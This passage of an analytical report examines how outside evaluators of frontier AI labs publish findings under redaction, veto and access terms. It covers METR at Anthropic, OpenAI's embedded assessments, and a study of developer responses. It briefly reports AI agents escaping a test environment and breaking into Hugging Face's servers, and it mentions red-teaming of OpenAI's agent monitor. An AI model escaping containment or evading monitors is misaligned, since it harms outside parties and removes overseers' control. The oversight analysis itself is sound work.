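OpenAI says it uses the agreements so that it can share non-public information, including models with fewer safeguards and the models' raw reasoning. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names three reports, by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, that were published after such a review. Those reports are evidence that OpenAI does give approval, but they can't show how often it has refused or what evaluators left out because they expected a refusal.

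### The principles of September 2026

Ten months later OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, on what it wants from outside assessors. The document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions. Ahmad wants assessors to have enough access to "reach their own conclusions" about whether the safeguards work.

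Assessors would examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as training a model or using it in-house. They would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training rewards deception, and they would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. An assessor who did all this would have much more to publish than one who ran a few tests the week before a launch.

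Giving a developer time to fix a finding matches what software vendors get under coordinated disclosure. Letting it request redactions gives it less power than letting it withhold approval, because the assessor can refuse. These terms would move evaluators some way towards the position of Project Zero, which hears a vendor's objections and then publishes. But the comparison holds only if someone other than the developer decides when the time is up, and if an assessor who refuses a redaction may still publish. Principles don't override a signed contract, so an evaluator would need both conditions in its own agreement.

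### Testers with an ordinary account

An outsider who tests a model through a normal paid account has signed no confidentiality agreement, and is in much the same position as SNOsoft. But the outsider has accepted the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to get around safeguards, and testing a safeguard requires trying to get around it. The developer can also close the account within hours, whereas a software vendor could rarely take back a copy it had sold.

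Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's text-to-image model would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed Southen's account, and then others that Southen opened to continue the tests. Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus published the images anyway. A banned tester can still publish what they already have, but they can't find more or check whether a promised fix works.

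In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers protect good-faith testing with two kinds of safe harbour. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue testers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Speakers at a workshop that October supported the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, who studies AI audits, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that auditors face.

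Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, told the workshop that existing law covers security testing of software but needs to explicitly cover other AI problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. By then, the US government had exempted good-faith security research from the copyright law that HP cited against SNOsoft. Researchers asked for a similar exemption for AI testing, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because it thought companies' control of their own platforms was a bigger obstacle than that law. If that is right, changing copyright law wouldn't have helped Southen much.

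Geiger also said real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for protection, which suggests advocates didn't have many. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the problem is small, because testers who decide not to start a project have little reason to tell anyone.

A safe harbour could also reduce testers' leverage. If it protects only testers who follow the developer's disclosure policy, and that policy sets no deadline for the developer, a tester would have to give up the threat to publish to be protected from a lawsuit. A policy with a fixed deadline would avoid this.

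Testers are most free to publish findings about models whose weights anyone can download. Such a model runs on the tester's own machine, like a purchased copy of Solaris, so the developer can't cut off the tester's access. But the developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so there may be no remedy for the tester to ask for.

### The next invitation

An evaluator that may legally publish still has to consider whether the developer will invite it back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its member companies as engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. The developer judges what would be useful, and the document describes no rule requiring a company to invite back an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it.

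METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on arrangements that had required approval for certain reports. But each company could redact or anonymize its own non-public information, and could leave silently at any point before approving the use of that information. The public would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked where the report was going.

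METR acknowledged that it offered the silent exit partly because its work relies on strong relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

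Leaving out a claim that METR couldn't defend would be sensible whatever its relationship with the companies. Leaving out the comparisons is a bigger loss, because customers can't switch to a safer product if the evaluator avoids saying which company did worse.

Companies also depend on METR to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum's report also notes that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of this kind. A company that dropped METR might therefore struggle to find a well-known replacement, which gives METR some bargaining power as long as companies want a respected evaluator.

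### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the result. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator that relies on repeat business can still worry about losing the next contract.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally, and outside organizations ran the other 166 or so. Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and some fund the evaluators they use. The rest of the money comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

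An evaluator that works for several developers loses less if one of them drops it, but the others will notice if it publishes something against a company's wishes. Concentrated funding adds a similar risk, because one donor's change of mind could affect several evaluators at once. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it can't show whether any funder has influenced a report.

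Evaluators can protect the small ones among them by all asking for the same terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. If an evaluator turns down a contract that falls below such a standard, the developer can't hire a more obliging rival, provided the rivals keep to the standard too. Getting them all to do so is becoming harder as Accenture and other large firms enter the field.

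### Promises of access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Later that month, OpenAI said it would open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in development.

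In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also jointly pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) by Anthropic, one of the signatories. This pledge does not by itself entitle evaluators to publish anything, so what their contracts allow still matters.

Anthropic's first new partner was Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments use AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic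 is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but it earns money from helping clients adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it is letting evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

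METR's other work with Anthropic that autumn had more restrictive terms. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

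| METR's work in 2026 | What a company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, or leave silently beforehand |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Review and edit the text |
| Review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report (October) | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Embedded work at Anthropic (announced in October) | Require some redactions |

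Losing the veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it on the October review. A company with a veto can wait to see what the evaluator finds, and an evaluator who knows this may soften a conclusion in advance. Without the veto, Anthropic has to expect that a bad verdict will be published. The software finders' threat depended on the same expectation. However, the verdict is more certain to be published than the evidence behind it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used its redaction rights.

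### The dispute over METR's independence

SE Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." Gyges was responding to Amodei's essay, particularly the comparison with bank supervisors, a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access.

The main objection concerns personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

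METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which the companies otherwise sell. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges says Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, where its former chief executive now works. Gyges suspects that Coefficient's grant to the programme was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

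METR's account confirms several of the facts and makes them look more favorable. METR gets most of its funding from donations, including from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI office. It does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction. It calls the free tokens significant. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

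Anthropic's test of independence is narrower than an accountant's. Under it, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but the test doesn't settle what to do about friendships. METR meets the financial criteria more easily than the operational one, since it can't do this work without models and access that the company provides.

METR has not claimed the powers that Gyges says it lacks. In an older statement, reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written that September in a personal capacity, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra (2026) also thought it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because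 there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to the comparison with bank supervisors than to METR.

Gyges blames METR for not correcting that comparison, and others have attacked evaluators on similar grounds. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Those ties could make an evaluator more alarmed about AI as easily as more lenient towards a company.

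Gyges's lowest-ranked objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access, but this may be the most serious one for a threat to publish. Anthropic could still do so even if METR moved offices, paid for its tokens and hired staff who had never met anyone from Anthropic. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wanted Anthropic at least to sign an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

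Anthropic would damage its reputation by throwing METR out, because it has announced the arrangement publicly and people would ask why it had ended. The damage would be greatest just after a critical report. This protects METR better against an open dismissal than against a slow loss of access, such as fewer meetings or a narrower project next time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who will answer its questions. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident.

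One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

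ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Mikita Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and any foul play in communicating with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

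OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The two accounts may overlap more than either side suggests. An employee could break a rule about sensitive information while talking to METR and believe the job required it. Without the details, neither outsiders nor other employees can judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished candour. The letter says that some employees are now afraid to speak, and anyone who isn't sure what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

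OpenAI did not end its work with METR, at least in the following weeks. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses, though they may have done this before the dismissals. In November OpenAI named METR among the first participants in its programme of embedded assessments. OpenAI's staff may still have become more guarded with METR, which a list of projects wouldn't show.

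## Publishing a warning without the details

An evaluator who can't safely publish how a model helps with a weapon may still be able to publish that it does. People who found software flaws tried this years earlier, telling the public that a product had a flaw but withholding the details an attacker would need to exploit it.

### Litchfield's one-week alerts

On 27 May 2002, David Litchfield, whose demonstration code the Slammer worm's author may later have copied, announced that he would no longer automatically wait for a patch before telling the public about a flaw. Fisher reported in *Patch or No, Flaws to Go Public* (2002) that Litchfield planned to give each vendor a week and then publish a "Vendor Notification Alert", which would disclose that the flaw existed and describe any workaround without explaining the flaw.

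Litchfield had lost patience with what he called "lethargy" among vendors. He also disliked that they saved up patches for one large update, which left customers exposed in the meantime. By his account, Microsoft had just decided not to patch a flaw he had found right away. He objected that Microsoft was judging the risk for customers who could have judged it themselves.

So Litchfield wanted to inform customers as well as put pressure on vendors. A retailer who learns that its web-shop software leaks addresses can take the receipt page offline and call the vendor to ask when the patch is coming. A few hundred such calls burden the vendor even if no thief ever learns the details.

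Fisher expected opposition from vendors and from security specialists who thought nobody should mention a flaw before a patch existed. Their worry was reasonable, because a workaround reveals part of the flaw. A thief who reads "Take the receipt page offline" knows which page to look at, and with a flaw that simple, needs no more help. But if the flaw is deep inside a database server, an attacker who knows which feature to examine may still have weeks of skilled work to do.

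### Project Zero's notices

Google's Project Zero began a trial of something similar in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date its deadline expires. It holds back technical details and exploit code until later.

Willis, who announced the trial, was mainly concerned about fixes that took too long to reach users. Many products contain another company's code. A chip designer may fix its graphics software quickly, but the phone makers that use it can take months to include the fix, leaving their customers exposed in the meantime. With a public notice, the phone makers know that something is coming and can ask the chip designer about it. Willis accepted that a notice might bring only unwelcome attention to a vendor that doesn't supply other companies, but said such vendors accounted for a minority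 of the team's reports.

Willis also thought that a notice without details would not help attackers much. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now. Project Zero has since announced the end of its 90-day deadline, partly because language models help attackers find flaws faster. If an attacker can cheaply have a model search any product, knowing which product has a flaw becomes more useful. A notice helps attackers less with a product like Android, which they will search anyway.

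Finders who used either scheme had a reason not to exaggerate. Once the patch arrived or Project Zero's deadline ran out, outsiders could see whether the flaw was as serious as the notice had suggested, and a finder who raised false alarms would soon lose credibility.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a warning about the pace of Anthropic's research without giving a date for releasing the rest of the evidence. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, models could improve faster than people learn to control them.

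The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

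METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but was also very unsure of that.

Readers outside Anthropic can examine and dispute part of the case. Anthropic has its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that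 Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Even this part depended on what Anthropic was willing to release. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. That argument fails once the scores of unreleased models are included.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was more reassuring about immediate danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

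METR also compared Anthropic's public statement in August with the private version of the same report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the figure was to two. Anthropic apparently allowed METR to publish this unflattering comparison, which counts in its favour.

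### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But it disclosed at the top of its report that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Under METR's published approach to working with companies, it can say whether a company has redacted anything and whether its findings depend significantly on what was missing. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

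In November Anthropic said it had made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. In October it had given computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. The reason it gave for the redactions could be commercial or public-spirited. Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, and a company that believes AI is advancing too fast has a good reason not to help its rivals go faster. But a company that simply wants to stay ahead would redact the same pages. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction, and the people who made it might struggle to tell too.

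Mowshowitz says that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, and that METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration. Readers would especially want to check that conclusion, because a doubling that soon stalls is much less worrying than one that leads to another. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers can't see this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

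Redactions in some of METR's earlier work mattered less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

An evaluator can also criticize a company in detail without giving away secrets, if the weakness is in the company's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. It objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had since appeared. Readers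 can judge for themselves whether most of these criticisms are fair, which they can't do with a conclusion about bottlenecks when the analysis is missing.

### Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI

Eleven days after METR's report, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments. Apollo Research plans to publish two reports on its part of the work, covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

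This rule protects a finding better than the evidence for it. An embarrassing finding from inside a company will usually rest on confidential material, so OpenAI could legitimately ask for almost all the supporting evidence to be redacted. The finding would remain, along with a statement that Apollo Research had seen more evidence than it could publish.

Apollo Research has to be more careful with what employees tell it. It can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

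Project Zero does something similar when it labels a report "WontFix", which puts the vendor's refusal on record. A vendor that won't fix a flaw has made a clear choice, but OpenAI might decline to attest to a statement because the employee was mistaken, because the information is a trade secret, or because the statement would make the company look bad. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined can't tell which reason applies. One refusal therefore means little, though several on the same subject would be harder to explain innocently.

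Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted findings.

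Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its terms it can't publish any results about such models. This restriction could matter more than the redactions, because a redacted report still gives the public a verdict. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving the people who worked with it, it could tell the committee but not the public. An important part of METR's case about Anthropic came from unreleased models, and METR could not have published that part under Transluce's terms.

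### Objections to OpenAI's programme

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

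Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators notice what they are missing. An approval process makes this especially hard, because an evaluator has to know whom to ask for. An employee with bad news may also be reluctant to speak once OpenAI knows about the conversation, especially after the dismissals in the autumn.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

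That is a fair defence of a pilot, and Transluce expects to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI chose this level of access. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it had announced employee-like access for METR a month earlier. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started a programme voluntarily, but he thought it did not meet Altman's commitment.

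Narrow access also makes a short verdict easier to misread. "We found no sign of deception" is much weaker evidence from a team that saw a few chosen tests than from one that could read anything it wanted. Readers need to know what the evaluators were allowed to examine, even if the evaluators can't publish what they saw.

### How far to believe a bare verdict

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator then publishes a warning that includes no evidence. The reader should revise that estimate based on how often this evaluator warns about dangerous models and how often it warns about safe ones.

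Suppose an evaluator would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, it would warn about 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so 180 of its 260 warnings, or 69 per cent, would be right. The table compares this careful evaluator with two others, also using invented numbers.

| Evaluator | Warns about dangerous models | Warns about safe models | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
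|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The lenient evaluator warns only when the case is very clear, so its warnings are the most convincing and its silence is the least reassuring. In the dispute over METR's independence, SE Gyges suspects that METR's social ties make it too gentle with Anthropic. If so, readers should give more weight to METR's warning about the pace of research and less to its agreement that catastrophic risk was low. If instead its critics are right that evaluators with links to effective altruism are too alarmed about AI, readers should do the reverse.

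Readers don't know which row of the table applies. They could work it out by comparing an evaluator's past verdicts with the facts, as vendors and users could with Litchfield or Project Zero. But if the evidence behind most verdicts stays confidential, the evaluator never builds a record that readers can check, and they rely on what they already thought of it.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

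Six weeks before METR's report came out, Cotra argued that evaluators should practice "evidence transparency" by publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could read the report and form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluator's judgment.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so evaluators should spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing concrete evidence. Strict standards for the whole industry could come later, once people agree on what the risk is and how well companies' precautions work.

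Publishing the evidence would help with this. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from what is public, and they need enough detail to try a method themselves. Scientists outside the companies could also join the debate. They have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast, and might make a different trade-off between speed and safety. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly one.

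Anthropic's redactions conflict with the first of these aims. Cotra wants rivals to learn from what evaluators publish, while Anthropic removed information because rivals could learn from it. Both positions can be right about different information. Cotra was thinking of safety practices, such as how a company trains a model to behave well, and it would be good if every developer copied the best ones. METR was measuring how fast Anthropic improves its models, and much of what explains that speed would help a rival match it. The risk of rivals learning something would be a weaker reason for Anthropic to redact most of an assessment of its safeguards.

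Cotra accepted that evaluators could not publish everything, because they had limited time and needed to protect companies' intellectual property. Cotra considered METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident fairly close to complete. It explained METR's methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as Cotra could. Even a careful reader could not interpret METR's November report on Anthropic that well.

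The case for publishing the evidence is weaker for weapons, where the evidence may itself be dangerous. An independent body could check the evidence in private and vouch for it, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests. Readers would then need to trust two organizations, but a mistake would mislead them only if both organizations made it.

### What a warning can still achieve

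Even with so much missing, METR's report led many people to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz. He found this odd because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for the model Opus 5.5. One explanation is that people trust an outsider more than a company describing its own products. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, considered the findings significant partly because most details about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies.

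A warning also gives other people something to ask about. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see METR's full report. METR's table of redacted evidence would be much more useful to investigators than a one-line verdict, because it would show them what to request.

Heavy redaction has a drawback for the company too, as long as the evaluator can mention it. Both Brinsa and Bot Mutiny put the redactions in their headlines. A reader who knows that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence may imagine something worse than what was there. That risk gives a company some reason to redact less, though Anthropic evidently thought it worth taking this time.

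It is less clear that the verdict itself hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing for an initial public offering that Chan and Huamani reported could be the largest ever. News that its models were improving twice as fast as before might alarm investors, but it might also make them want to buy shares. By contrast, no Bugtraq post about a security hole made the vendor's product look better. A finding that a model helps people make weapons would be worse for business, although it would also publicize how capable the model is.

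A warning about a dangerous capability can attract attackers, and METR's finding could similarly encourage other developers to use AI in research, because they now have an outside estimate that it has helped Anthropic. The leading companies were already trying this, so they probably learned little from the estimate, but a company further behind might take it as a reason to try harder.

An AI evaluator that publishes a verdict also has little left to threaten with. The developer can usually expect the details to stay secret, because the evaluator either considers them too dangerous to publish or has agreed to redactions. A software vendor that ignored a notice could expect the details to follow, since Litchfield already knew them when he published an alert and Project Zero gives the date on which it will release them.

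The evaluator can still repeat the warning by reporting at each new release that the developer has not dealt with the problem. It could also keep a public list of unresolved findings, as Project Zero does with flaws that have passed their deadline. Customers and officials may overlook one warning, but ignoring a finding that has been listed for a year is harder to excuse. Repetition works only if the evaluator still has enough access to check the model, and if somebody with power over it cares whether the problem has been fixed. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on developers' decisions.

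## What AI developers do with outside findings

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Apollo Research's worry about influence is justified, because companies seldom explain why they changed a model. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for signs of influence that companies and policymakers had left in public. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published their results in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on 18 November 2026.

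### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

Some findings are favorable, such as a safeguard that held up, so the researchers picked out 211 adverse ones. Each came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard. The researchers judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as relying on an outsider's definition of danger. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

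They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179. They counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that were proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse, and a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
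| Significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Documented company response | 25 | 14% |

The other 154 findings (86 per cent) had no such response on the public record. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Inaction or silence

A developer may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. The study counted only the findings for which developers documented their action and credited the evaluator, which came to 14 per cent. The share that developers acted on could be higher. It would be 14 per cent if they documented and credited every action, 50 per cent if they did so for 28 per cent of their actions, and 90 per cent if they did so for about 16 per cent.

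A low d can have ordinary causes. Describing how a jailbreak was blocked may help people find a way around the block. A company may also combine twenty reports into one round of retraining and be unable to say which report led to which change. Its lawyers may not want it to confirm that a product on sale was dangerous.

Crediting an outside finding takes little effort, and developers like to show that they listen to outside testers. If they had made specific changes in response to most of these findings, they would probably have mentioned it more than 25 times. It is unclear from the study how much of the gap is due to unreported changes, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

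Some of the 154 findings may not have needed a new response. If a developer already knew its model could help with biology and released it with strong filters for that reason, it has little to add when an outsider confirms the capability. Developers also had less than four months to respond to a finding published in August 2026 before the study came out. And some academics may have published their findings without telling the developer, which might not have noticed them.

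The 25 documented responses may instead overstate evaluators' influence, because a company that credits an outsider for a new safeguard may have been planning it already, as one reader suspected of the EZPhotoSales patch in 2007. So the study gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on that influence. It appropriately concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can verify and attribute.

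The figures don't measure the threat to publish very well either. Every finding in the sample came from a published report, so the evaluator could no longer threaten to reveal it. If a developer fixed something to keep a finding from being published, the sample would not include that case. The study does suggest that publication alone, at least as evaluators have done it so far, rarely leads to a visible fix.

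### Why patch records look so much better

Of the flaws Project Zero reported between 2015 and 2019, vendors fixed 97.5 per cent before the deadline or its extension ran out. That figure and the 14 per cent measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, but not with software security.

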